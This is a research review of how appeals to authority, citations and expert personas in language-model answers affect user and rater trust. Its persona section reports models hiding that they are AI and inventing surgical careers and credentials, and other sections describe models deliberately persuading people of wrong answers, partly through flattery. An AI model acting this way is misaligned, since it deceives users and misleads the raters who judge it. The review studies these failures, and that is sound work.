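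People trained in the relevant field should label at least part of the sample, because a lay annotator may not recognise a guideline's name or notice that a cited case is irrelevant. To measure agreement on rare appeals, researchers could search for likely phrases and give annotators a few hundred of the passages they find. They should still use a random sample to estimate how often appeals occur, since the search results will contain too many of them.

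## Experiments with cited sources and persuasive model answers

Counting appeals to authority doesn't show how readers respond to them. The cited source is the easiest of the four forms to test, because an experimenter can add a link to an answer without changing its wording.

### Adding citations to a chatbot's answers

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust in an experiment with 303 people in March 2024. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered each in at most three sentences. Depending on their group, participants saw no citations, one citation per answer, or five. Each citation appeared as a small number, and its web address showed only when the participant held the mouse over it. For 110 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses came from a web search for pages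 relevant to the answer. The other 87 saw addresses picked at random from those used for earlier participants' questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The rise from none to one was statistically significant but only about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference between one and five was not significant.

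A regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics estimated that having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that having random ones lowered it by 0.27. On the simplest reading, answers with random citations scored only about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

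The loss from random citations is also hard to explain. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, and on the rest a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. The checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. If the loss came only from addresses that people saw, each checked answer would have had to lose about 2.7 points to lower the overall average by 0.27.

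Part of the loss may therefore reflect differences between the people in the two groups. Each participant saw the same kind of citation throughout, but the regression treats one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.3, for example, the true standard errors are about 1.9 times the published ones. The gain from citations would then still be statistically significant, but the loss from random ones would not.

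Participants trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations. Ding and colleagues had predicted a link between checking and low trust, on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust. An odd web address could also lower trust, and the experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose when to check. Checking a random citation didn't make people trust the chatbot's later answers less.

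"Checking" here meant looking at a web address, and even a relevant address might not have supported the answer, because the search ran after ChatGPT had written the answer. Nobody marked the answers as right or wrong, so the experiment measures how citations affect trust on average, but not whether they increase approval more for wrong answers than for right ones.

### What users chose when they could compare answers

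*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied citations on a much larger scale, but did not control which citations appeared in each answer. Visitors to a public website put questions to two anonymous models that could search the web, then voted for the answer they preferred. They cast more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks on answers from 13 models.

To see which features went with winning, they used a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from pairwise contests. With one feature added, it has this form:

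log odds that A beats B = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + β × (A's feature − B's feature)

If β is positive, answers with more of the feature tend to win, after allowing for how often each model wins overall. β was 0.21 for the number of citations and 0.33 for the length of the answer.

The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the text. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the page it cited, and labelled the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the one that leads by one unit in supporting citations, on the study's normalised scale, has about a 57% chance of winning. A one-unit lead in irrelevant citations gives almost the same chance. Contradicting citations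 had no significant association with votes.

Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational", and these coefficients can't prove that citations lead users to vote for an answer. A model that happens to find good material for one question may write a better answer and also cite more pages, and the strength terms account only for each model's average quality. Longer answers also have more room for citations, and users preferred longer answers. Labelling errors could make the two main coefficients look more alike than they should, because some citations labelled irrelevant would really be supporting ones. The researchers treat the votes as users' personal preferences, not as a measure of correctness.

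Irrelevant citations did worse than relevant ones in the experiment but about as well in the Search Arena votes. One possible reason for this apparent conflict is that the citations were irrelevant to different degrees. In the experiment, a question about the Moon might get a random citation to a page about tax. In Search Arena, the irrelevant pages were often on a related subject, or the answer drew an inference slightly beyond what the page said, so a user would have to read the page closely to notice the problem. The difference could also come from chance in the experiment, or from better answers having more citations of every kind in Search Arena.

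The number of citations also mattered in Search Arena, but in the experiment, citations after the first made no difference. People who see two answers side by side can compare the number of sources, while a person who sees one answer may only notice that it has some. The experiment also attached its five citations to at most three sentences, whereas Search Arena answers with more citations may have covered more material.

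Neither study gives much evidence that readers reliably tell good citations from bad ones. Readers can check a cited source, but participants in the experiment looked at the source addresses for fewer than one answer in ten.

### Advisers who are always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested how far people follow a language model that argues with them, and whether they stop once it has proved unreliable.

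Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options, one of them right, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make false claims. The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. It was always right for one group, always wrong for another and, in some experiments, right half the time for a third. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

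The four experiments changed the conditions as follows:

- **Experiment 1** had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. The final question was one they felt unsure about.
- **Experiment 2** had 128 students and was the same, except that nobody told them the correct answers.
- **Experiment 3** had 420 students and assigned feedback at random. The final question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong about it. Half the students saw only a one-line hint instead of a conversation.
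- **Experiment 4** used feedback and compared GPT-5 with human advisers, most of whom were no better informed than the people they advised. The 263 participants who received advice were adults from an online panel, and they felt confident about most of the questions.

The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer on the final question.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
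|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: model, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: model, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: model, conversation | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: model, conversation | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: model, conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human, conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

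Participants relied much less on a model that had been wrong when they received feedback, but without feedback the model's record made no significant difference. The 48% in the fourth row is especially striking because those students had started with a correct answer and an average confidence of about 95%. They had also just finished four conversations in which the adviser was wrong, including two about questions they had answered correctly and confidently.

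Trust in the models started high. In the first conversation of experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. A good record added little to this trust, and a poor one reduced it only when people had feedback. The second experiment is probably the closest match for raters, who often never learn which answers were right.

In these experiments, the one-line hints come closest to a bare appeal to authority. Students read that "The LLM Assistant says" a certain answer was correct, with no reason given. Without feedback, 16% to 19% of students gave up a confident, correct answer after reading such a hint. Jones and colleagues estimate that chance would have produced about 3%. However, they didn't test the same hint without a named source, so some students may have switched only because being contradicted made them reconsider.

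Reasons helped people distinguish true claims from false ones, at least when they were confident. In the first four rounds of experiment 3, among students without feedback who disagreed with the adviser, conversations persuaded 81% when the adviser was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints persuaded 25% and 32%, respectively. Unlike a bare assertion, an argument can contradict itself or conflict with something the listener knows.

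This advantage for the truth depended heavily on how confident the participant was. Jones and colleagues analyzed conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the model's position was independent of its record. They estimate that arguing for the truth made a model about 17 percentage points more persuasive to someone who was 90% confident in the opposing answer, but only about 1 point more persuasive to someone who was 50% confident in it. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

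People who said they disliked effortful thinking were easier to persuade, much as the two-route theory from the 1980s would predict. Self-rated knowledge of the subject made no consistent difference. The participants had no financial incentive to answer correctly, which may have made them more willing to defer.

### What appeals to authority did in those conversations

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label 3,563 conversations for 14 features of how the advisers argued, including appeals to experts, research or institutions. It found such appeals in 6.5% of the conversations with models and 5.9% of those with human advisers. These rates are close to the low rates in the previous section and, like some of them, leave out appeals that the labelling model classified as minor.

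Two human coders labelled a sample of 140 conversations, with a kappa of 0.56 for authority. The labelling instructions define this category broadly, giving "pilots confirm" and "mathematically proven" as examples, although a reader might take the second as a claim about evidence. They also list "pilots confirm this view frequently" as an example of a fabricated statement. A conversation can be labelled for both authority and fabrication, but the published results don't separate true appeals to authority from fabricated ones.

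Models were less persuasive when they appealed to authority. Among people who initially disagreed with the model, the odds of persuasion were 0.56 times as high in conversations with an appeal as in those without one, after adjusting for the participant's confidence, the truth of the model's position and the experiment. For a model that would otherwise persuade 70% of people, this corresponds to persuading about 57%.

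The association doesn't show that appeals to authority put people off. The models used them more often with people who disagreed, and may have turned to them when a conversation was already going badly. The association was no longer significant when the researchers controlled for other features of the conversation, including whether the participant argued back. Appeals to authority in the adviser's first message didn't predict the outcome either.

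Flattery had the strongest positive association with persuasion, and this held in every version of the analysis. When the adviser's first message complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high. Even this association may not be causal, because a model might compliment people who already seem inclined to agree. The researchers could adjust only for signs of that inclination in the participant's opening message.

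### Persuaders with money at stake

People might examine a model's claims more carefully when they stand to lose money. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which quiz takers earned rewards for correct answers, and human persuaders earned rewards when quiz takers chose the answers the persuaders were assigned to promote. In the first study, 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-option questions about trivia, illusions and future events. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to promote either the right answer or the wrong one.

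| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the promoted answer when it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Chose the promoted answer when it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy with a truthful persuader | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy with a deceptive persuader | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone were right 70.2% of the time, which is the baseline for the last two rows. The first two rows come from a separate calculation and don't match the last two exactly. Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong answers. It was more persuasive than the paid humans in both cases, by 3.5 points when it was truthful and 10 points when it was deceptive.

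A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found a similar pattern. Quiz takers' accuracy rose from 75.3% to 83.6% when the model argued for right answers and fell to 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones. Financial rewards therefore did not stop either model from misleading some quiz takers, although most still rejected the wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues also found some sign that people learn. Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while compliance with its right answers didn't fall significantly. After a quiz taker had rejected one of Claude's wrong answers with at least 80% confidence, later compliance was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Compliance with human persuaders didn't fall in the same situation. The students in the previous experiments, by contrast, resisted false claims in early rounds but didn't trust the adviser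 any less on the final question. The difference could be because the quiz takers had money at stake or because they received a mixture of true and false advice. People who confidently reject a wrong answer may also be harder to persuade in general.

The researchers measured several features of the persuaders' language to find out why Claude did better than humans. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans about 14, but the amount of text didn't clearly explain the gap. Only the use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" consistently helped explain it. Claude used these words more than the humans did, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them more. The researchers estimated that this accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8.

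That result is about confident tone, and the analysis didn't test appeals to authority. A persuader who writes "Scientists have completely ruled this out" uses an extreme word and appeals to experts in the same sentence, so some of the apparent effect of confidence could come from the appeal to authority. It could also come from something else, because the study didn't assign persuaders to use or avoid extreme words, and DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

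### Sources and beliefs about conspiracies

The conspiracy study by Costello and colleagues looks promising for finding out whether a model persuades people by referring to credible sources. Conversations with a model lowered people's confidence in their own conspiracy theories. On a 0-to-100 scale, confidence fell by about 7 points for theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life and 7.5 for theories about the killing of Charlie Kirk, relative to people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

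Costello and colleagues counted how often the model advised people to consult reliable sources, but their main results don't relate those counts to how much each person's belief changed, so the counts can't show whether the advice helped. They recommend that future experiments randomly vary the strategies a model uses.

Another part of the study is more informative about cited sources. Some participants read a list of 15 facts with supporting citations instead of talking to a model about the event. For the Trump shooting, the citations were to news organisations such as the Associated Press, Fox News and CNN. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list did in the first experiment and by 6.5 points more in the second. By subtraction, the list lowered belief by only about 1 point compared with the unrelated chat.

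A list of well-sourced facts therefore did little to change these people's minds. The researchers didn't test the same list without citations, so the result doesn't show what effect the citations had. The participants also differed from typical raters, since they already believed in a conspiracy and may have distrusted the news organisations the list cited.

### The missing comparison

None of these five studies added "experts agree" or "this is standard practice" to a model's answer while keeping everything else the same. Ding and colleagues came closest, but they added numbered links rather than words, and they didn't know which answers were right. The other studies either observed what models wrote or changed the whole conversation.

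The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers would take a large set of questions with known answers, write a right and a wrong answer to each, and show every rater one randomly chosen version. For the p-value example, the versions might begin like this:

| Version | Sentence added before the answer | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | None | The baseline |
| Filler | "Here is the answer to your question." | The effect of extra words |
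| Confident | "This is definitely the correct reading." | The effect of tone |
| Consensus | "Statisticians agree on this reading." | A claim of consensus |
| Practice | "This is the standard reading in published research." | A reference to standard practice |

The filler controls for length, because users in Search Arena preferred longer answers. Liu and colleagues linked extreme words to persuasion, so the confident version controls for tone. If raters approve the consensus version more often than the bare one but no more often than the confident one, the appeal to statisticians has had no effect beyond that of its tone.

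Such an experiment would need many ratings. Suppose raters approve 30% of wrong answers without an appeal and 35% with one. Researchers would need about 1,400 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. To detect that an appeal raises approval by 5 points more for wrong answers than for right ones, they would need about 2,700 ratings in each of four groups, or nearly 11,000 in all. These figures assume that every rating comes from a different person. If each rater judges ten answers, the analysis must account for some raters being more generous than others, and researchers will probably need more ratings.

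The same design could test conditions that seemed to matter in the existing studies. Some raters could judge single answers while others compare pairs, because the number of citations was associated with preference only when people saw two answers together. Others could learn after each rating whether the answer was right. If appeals to authority influence raters the way a persuasive adviser influenced the students, the boost these appeals give wrong answers should shrink in the group with feedback and stay about the same in the group without it.

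## Expert personas in audits, user studies and deployed products

An expert persona is harder to test than an added phrase such as "statisticians agree", because it can change everything the model writes, including the facts it states. Developers usually create a persona with a system prompt (such as "You are a cardiologist"), which the model receives before the conversation and users normally don't see. The persona may affect what the model claims about itself, how good its answers are and how much people trust them. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately.

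### How models explain their expertise

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked models in professional roles where their expertise came from. The audit covered 16 open-weight models released between May 2024 and August 2025. Diep held 50 conversations with each model under each of six system prompts. Four of the prompts assigned a profession, for example "You are a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centers". The other two were neutral. One was blank, and the other described the model as an AI assistant.

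In every conversation, the model was asked the same four questions in the same order: how it had acquired its expertise, where its ability to reason came from, what its limitations were, and how it knew that its explanations of itself were accurate. A language model then judged whether each of the 19,200 answers revealed, directly or indirectly, that an AI had written it.

| System prompt | Revealed AI, first answer | Revealed AI, all four answers |
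|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 100% | 99.9% |
| Blank | 100% | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

Across the four professions, models revealed that they were AI in 36.2% of answers, but the average for the first question alone was about 10%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because few people question a chatbot four times about its background. The later questions also came closer to asking about AI directly. Because the order never varied, the audit can't separate the effect of a question from that of its position.

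The financial advisor and the neurosurgeon both need formal qualifications, yet their rates were far apart. Because Diep tested only one wording for each role, the difference may come from the prompts rather than the professions. The neurosurgeon's prompt described a famous surgeon with 25 years of experience, while the advisor's described only someone who had helped hundreds of clients.

Models also differed greatly. Llama 3.1 8B revealed that it was an AI in 2.8% of its answers across the four professions, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 74.2%. Larger models weren't reliably more likely to disclose this. A model's rate could also vary greatly by role. One small Gemma model was 69 percentage points more likely to reveal that it was an AI when playing a financial advisor than when playing a neurosurgeon. The audit included no closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

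### Silence about being an AI and invented biographies

These figures don't show how often models invent credentials. Asked about its limitations, a model in the neurosurgeon role might write that medicine changes quickly and that it hasn't examined the patient, without revealing that it is an AI or making a false claim about a career. A model might also mention its training data and then claim years of experience in the operating theatre. Diep's rules count that answer as revealing an AI, because any such sign takes priority. The share of answers with a false biography, which Diep didn't measure, could therefore be lower or higher than the share that didn't disclose an AI.

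Some of the biographies were elaborate. In one conversation, Llama 4 Scout described medical school, a six-year residency, several fellowships, thousands of operations and membership of two professional associations. The prompt had mentioned only 25 years of experience and top medical centres, and the model made up the rest. It then discussed the limits of its knowledge while still speaking as a surgeon. A reader who takes such modesty as a sign of honesty could trust the biography more.

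The model was following an instruction to be a neurosurgeon, so the audit doesn't show that models invent careers unprompted. Diep calls the accounts "credential fabrication" to describe the behaviour, without claiming that the models intended to deceive.

The judge's labels were fairly reliable. Diep labelled a sample of answers without seeing them, and the two sets of labels agreed on 95% of the 177 sampled answers in the final data. In seven of the nine disagreements, only the judge's label indicated a sign of an AI. If the judge made such mistakes at a similar rate throughout, they could account for the entire 3.8% rate in the neurosurgeon's first answers.

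### One sentence of permission

In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and changed the rest of the prompt slightly. With the original wording, models revealed that they were AI in 22.7% of answers. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised the rate to 26.2%, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Replacing "You are" with "You are roleplaying as" lowered it to 12.4%.

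The models were therefore able to describe themselves accurately while in the role. The experiment doesn't identify what caused their silence. A plausible explanation is that a general call for honesty leaves unclear what to do when the assigned biography is false, while the specific sentence makes it clear. "Roleplaying" may have had the opposite effect by making it clearer that the task was to stay in character.

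The sentence's effect varied widely between models. The share of answers in which the model revealed itself rose from 0.5% to 90% for Mistral Small 3.2, stayed below 3% for two Gemma models, and fell from 13.5% to 5.5% for Llama 4 Scout. The fall may be noise, because Llama 4 Scout had revealed itself in at most 2% of answers under the same original prompt in the main audit.

Diep revised the data in September 2026, generating new answers for two models whose hidden reasoning had been mixed up with their original answers in this experiment. Without those two models, the permission sentence still raised the rate from 23.1% to 63.8%.

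Permission of this kind helps only someone who asks, and a patient who reads "in my 25 years of practice" in an answer about headaches has to become suspicious before asking.

### Whether a persona makes answers more accurate

Giving a model a false biography as an expert might be justified if it made the model more accurate, but early findings were mixed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) cites reports from Xu and colleagues in 2023 and Kong and colleagues in 2024 that personas improved reasoning. It also cites a 2024 test by Zheng and colleagues, who tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit.

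Hu and colleagues ran their own tests on six models. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. Answers were scored against a key, not by anyone's impression of them. In one example from a different test, a small Mistral model correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when it played a mathematics expert.

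The same personas improved some open-ended answers. On a test in which a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, they raised scores by about 0.6 points for science questions and for extracting information from a text, but lowered coding scores by 0.65 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to structure and tone, since a persona gives the model no new facts. They suggest that a persona may also distract the model from recalling facts it has, but they don't test this explanation directly. Several of the models were small and are now old, so the size of the loss may be different for current models.

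In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,140 open-ended questions of the kind people ask professionals, covering 38 expert roles. GPT-4o mini answered each question without a role, with a simple expert role, and with more detailed roles that a program selected. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

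| | No role | Simple expert role | Detailed roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 3.99–4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.90–3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.51–4.55 |

The roles made answers look more expert, but also made them harder to read and no more accurate. Roles did better on requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, than on requests for an explanation. The accuracy ratings come from an automated rater, and nobody checked the facts independently.

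Results for newer models are more mixed. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned a model a role, and wrote a second version of each without the role. They also added instructions that a program could check, such as a ban on commas, and continued each conversation for three to five turns with a simulated user. The table shows how the role changed the scores of five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

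| Model | Correctness | Depth of expertise | Following checkable instructions | Avoiding unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +7.7 | −20.1 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.6 | +10.5 | −29.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +9.1 | +19.3 | −28.9 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.5 | +1.0 | −30.1 | −0.8 |

Correctness rose in seven of the eight models, which seems to contradict the MMLU result. The scoring may explain the difference. Here a language model judged correctness against a checklist, which a fuller answer has more chances to satisfy, whereas MMLU uses an answer key, so extra detail earns no credit. The newer models may also handle roles better.

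Ji and colleagues conclude that personas lead models to add more unsupported details, such as citations and statistics. Their figures only weakly support this, since scores got worse in six models and better in two, and no change exceeded 2.5 points. Still, one of their examples shows how a persona can lead a model to make other appeals to authority. In the role of a cardiologist, a model wrote a more expert guideline for treating heart failure and included a reference that they mark as fabricated.

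The choice of role also matters. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) found that giving models the role of an emergency doctor or nurse improved their performance on emergency cases. In primary care, medical personas often made performance worse, lowering accuracy by about 10 percentage points, even though such credentials may sound relevant to a patient.

These tests suggest that a persona improves the appearance of expertise more dependably than it improves accuracy, though they don't establish that personas generally make answers less accurate. In all eight of Ji's models, depth changed more favourably than correctness, and Xiao and colleagues found greater depth with no gain in accuracy. A rater who can recognise expert-sounding detail but can't check it is likely to overestimate how much the persona has improved the answer.

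### Whether people trust a persona more

Few experiments separate who seems to be speaking from how they speak and what they recommend, which researchers have to do to find out what makes a persona persuasive.

In a 2024 experiment, Metzger, Miller and colleagues varied how a chatbot spoke. According to Diep's summary, an authoritative style increased people's trust, and warning them beforehand that the chatbot might be inaccurate didn't reduce that trust. This is evidence about tone, which a persona often changes, but not about claiming a profession.

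Hwang, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the Persona of User's Family Member and the Doctor*, varied a chatbot's identity and tone together. They built three chatbots for 11 people with metabolic syndrome, a group of conditions that raises the risk of heart disease and diabetes. One was neutral, one imitated a family member of the participant and one imitated the participant's doctor. Each imitation had a suitable name and photograph, and the doctor rewrote the neutral chatbot's messages in his own style. Participants trusted the doctor version most, although one remarked that the basic content was the same in all three.

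A patient's trust in their own doctor rests on a real relationship, so the result may not apply to an invented "Dr Smith". The statistical test also treated the 11 people's 33 ratings as independent, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. The study did not compare right advice with wrong advice.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) included wrong advice as well as right advice. The participants were 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, known as ASHAs, who mostly support mothers and young children. They saw pictures of conversations with four chatbots that differed in name, image and wording. Within each set of right or wrong answers, all four chatbots gave the same recommendation.

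The neutral chatbot gave only the advice. The second reported what most ASHAs in the area did, much like a claim of consensus. The third told a story about a fellow ASHA, and the fourth cited the health department's guidelines. Each ASHA saw four answers, two right and two wrong on average, and said whether she would follow them.

The neutral version lets us calculate something close to approval lift, using willingness to follow advice instead of approval. The table combines routine and harder questions, using counts inferred from the published percentages.

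| Voice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Lift, right advice | Lift, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84% | 55% | | |
| What most ASHAs do | 79% | 69% | −5 points | +14 points |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 86% | 94% | +2 points | +40 points |
| Health department | 90% | 8% | +6 points | −47 points |

The department's official voice helped workers tell right advice from wrong. They followed its right advice slightly more often than the neutral chatbot's, and its wrong advice in only 2 cases out of 25. The friendly story made right and wrong advice harder to tell apart. The official version won only 11 preference comparisons, while workers chose the story in 53 of 61, so a preference survey would have favoured the chatbot that misled them most.

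This is an exception to the usual finding that expert sources are more persuasive. In interviews, workers said the formal style made them slow down and compare the advice with their training. They could also recognise some of the false attributions. One wrong answer cited guidelines as telling ASHAs to stop encouraging a hospital birth if the family refused. An ASHA trained on the guidelines might know that they contain no such rule, but she couldn't check a claim about what 81% of the ASHAs in her area do. A layperson wouldn't have the training to recognise the false citation.

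Wadhwa and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because the chatbot's name, image and wording all changed together. Each figure in the table is based on only 25 to 39 answers, and chance may have given some chatbots more obvious errors than others. The department's effect on wrong advice was still statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the result needs repeating with more people.

Content can also create an impression of expertise without any persona. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026), 100 adults on a large campus in Bangalore compared transcripts from two unnamed chatbots. The transcripts covered a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots asked similar questions and made the same diagnoses, but one followed clinical guidelines while the other recommended the antibiotics,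 antidiarrhoeal drug and injection that many local doctors give.

Overall, 54% of participants preferred the chatbot that gave the worse advice, which was not significantly different from an even split. Participants with a degree chose the accurate chatbot far more often (64%) than those without one (28%).

Several participants said the less accurate chatbot sounded like a doctor, and one pointed to its use of "a big medicine name". Others found it smarter or more empathetic, although the two chatbots differed only in the treatment they recommended. Participants seem to have judged expertise partly by whether the advice matched what doctors usually do. A wrong answer can therefore seem more expert because it matches common practice, even without the words "standard practice", as long as readers know the practice from their own lives.

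Raghunath and colleagues then added a short explanation to the accurate chatbot's advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. In a new group of 100 people, 85% preferred this chatbot to the less accurate one. Giving a reason seems to have overcome much of the disadvantage of unfamiliar advice, but the added text also acknowledged the treatment people expected, so the effect may not come from the reason alone. Some participants still preferred the brief prescription because their own doctors had no time to explain.

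### Chatbots that claim a licence

Outside experiments, the best-known disputes about false credentials concern therapy. Character.AI lets people create chatbots with names and personalities they choose, and some users have created therapist and psychologist characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Among many other claims, her complaint alleged that a chatbot had presented itself to him as a licensed psychotherapist. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so that allegation never went to trial.

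In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state authorities to investigate therapist chatbots on Character.AI and on Meta's AI Studio. They alleged that the chatbots falsely claimed to be licensed.

Revealing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't correct everything else it says about itself. Character.AI displayed a notice that its characters were not real people, but a user might read that notice and also read a chatbot's claim to hold a licence. Similarly, an answer in Diep's audit could mention training data and still describe a career in surgery.

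The FTC acted against DoNotPay for advertising its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". It alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company settled, and the FTC's final order of 2025 forbids it to make such claims without evidence. The case was about how well the product worked and did not depend on anyone believing that DoNotPay was a person.

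California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms in a product or its advertising that imply a licensed human health professional is giving the advice. The boards that license those professions can enforce the law. A medical chatbot that told Californian patients it had completed a surgical residency would appear to break this rule, even if its advice were correct.

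The law covers only health care, so it wouldn't apply to the false biostatistician in the p-value example. It probably doesn't apply to a chatbot that writes "doctors agree" either, because that phrase doesn't imply that a doctor is giving the advice.

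## Lay raters and expert raters compared

People with no training in statistics or medicine often have little to go on except how an answer sounds, so an appeal to authority might sway them more than it sways professionals. To test this, researchers would measure the approval lift on wrong answers (how much approval rises when the appeal is present) in each group and subtract one from the other:

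lay–expert gap = L(wrong, lay) − L(wrong, expert)

A positive gap means that the appeal raises approval more among lay raters than among expert raters. No published study appears to have measured this gap for language models' answers, since that would require varying the appeal, the correctness of the answer and the expertise of the raters in one experiment.

### An invented example

Suppose that opening the false p-value answer with "Statisticians agree" raises approval from 40% to 52% among lay raters and from 15% to 18% among statisticians.

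| | Lay raters | Statisticians |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without the appeal | 40% | 15% |
| Approval with the appeal | 52% | 18% |
| Lift in percentage points | 12 | 3 |
| Relative increase | 30% | 20% |
| Increase in log-odds | 0.49 | 0.22 |

In percentage points, the lay raters' lift is four times the statisticians', a gap of 9 points. As a relative increase, it is only one and a half times as large. The last row uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of approvals divided by rejections. On this scale, the lay raters' increase is ln(0.52/0.48) − ln(0.40/0.60), or about 0.49, a little over twice the statisticians' 0.22.

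Here the appeal moved the lay raters more than the statisticians on every scale, but that won't always happen. If the statisticians' approval had gone from 15% to 24%, their lift would be 9 points, still below the lay raters' 12. But their relative increase would be 60% and their log-odds would rise by 0.58, both larger than the lay raters' figures.

Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many extra mistakes will enter the training data. In the first example, that is 120 per 1,000 lay ratings of wrong answers and 30 per 1,000 expert ratings. Log-odds are better for testing whether the two groups give the phrase "statisticians agree" the same weight as evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so a statistician who is nearly sure that an answer is wrong should move by fewer percentage points than an undecided lay rater, even if both trust the phrase equally.

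The choice of scale also affects how many ratings the study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 9-point gap at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 740 ratings in each of the four groups, assuming every rating comes from a different person. To detect the difference in log-odds, they would need about 2,500 in each group, and half of all the ratings would have to come from statisticians.

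### Knowing the answer and resisting the appeal

An appeal to authority may raise approval less among experts than among lay raters because many experts know the answer is wrong, so a smaller lift doesn't show that experts resist the appeal. Suppose that five in eight statisticians recognise the error and reject the answer with or without the appeal, while the other three respond as lay raters do, with 40% approving without the appeal and 52% with it. Approval among all the statisticians then rises from 15% to 19.5%. That lift is 4.5 points, compared with 12 for lay raters, although none of the statisticians is better than a lay rater at ignoring the appeal.

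On these assumptions, knowledge accounts for 7.5 points of the 9-point gap, and resistance for the remaining 1.5. The right scale for comparing the groups also depends on the assumptions. If knowledge is all-or-nothing, two equally susceptible groups will show the same relative increase (30% in each), but not the same increase in log-odds. Researchers can't tell from approval rates alone whether knowledge works this way, so they need to measure raters' knowledge as well.

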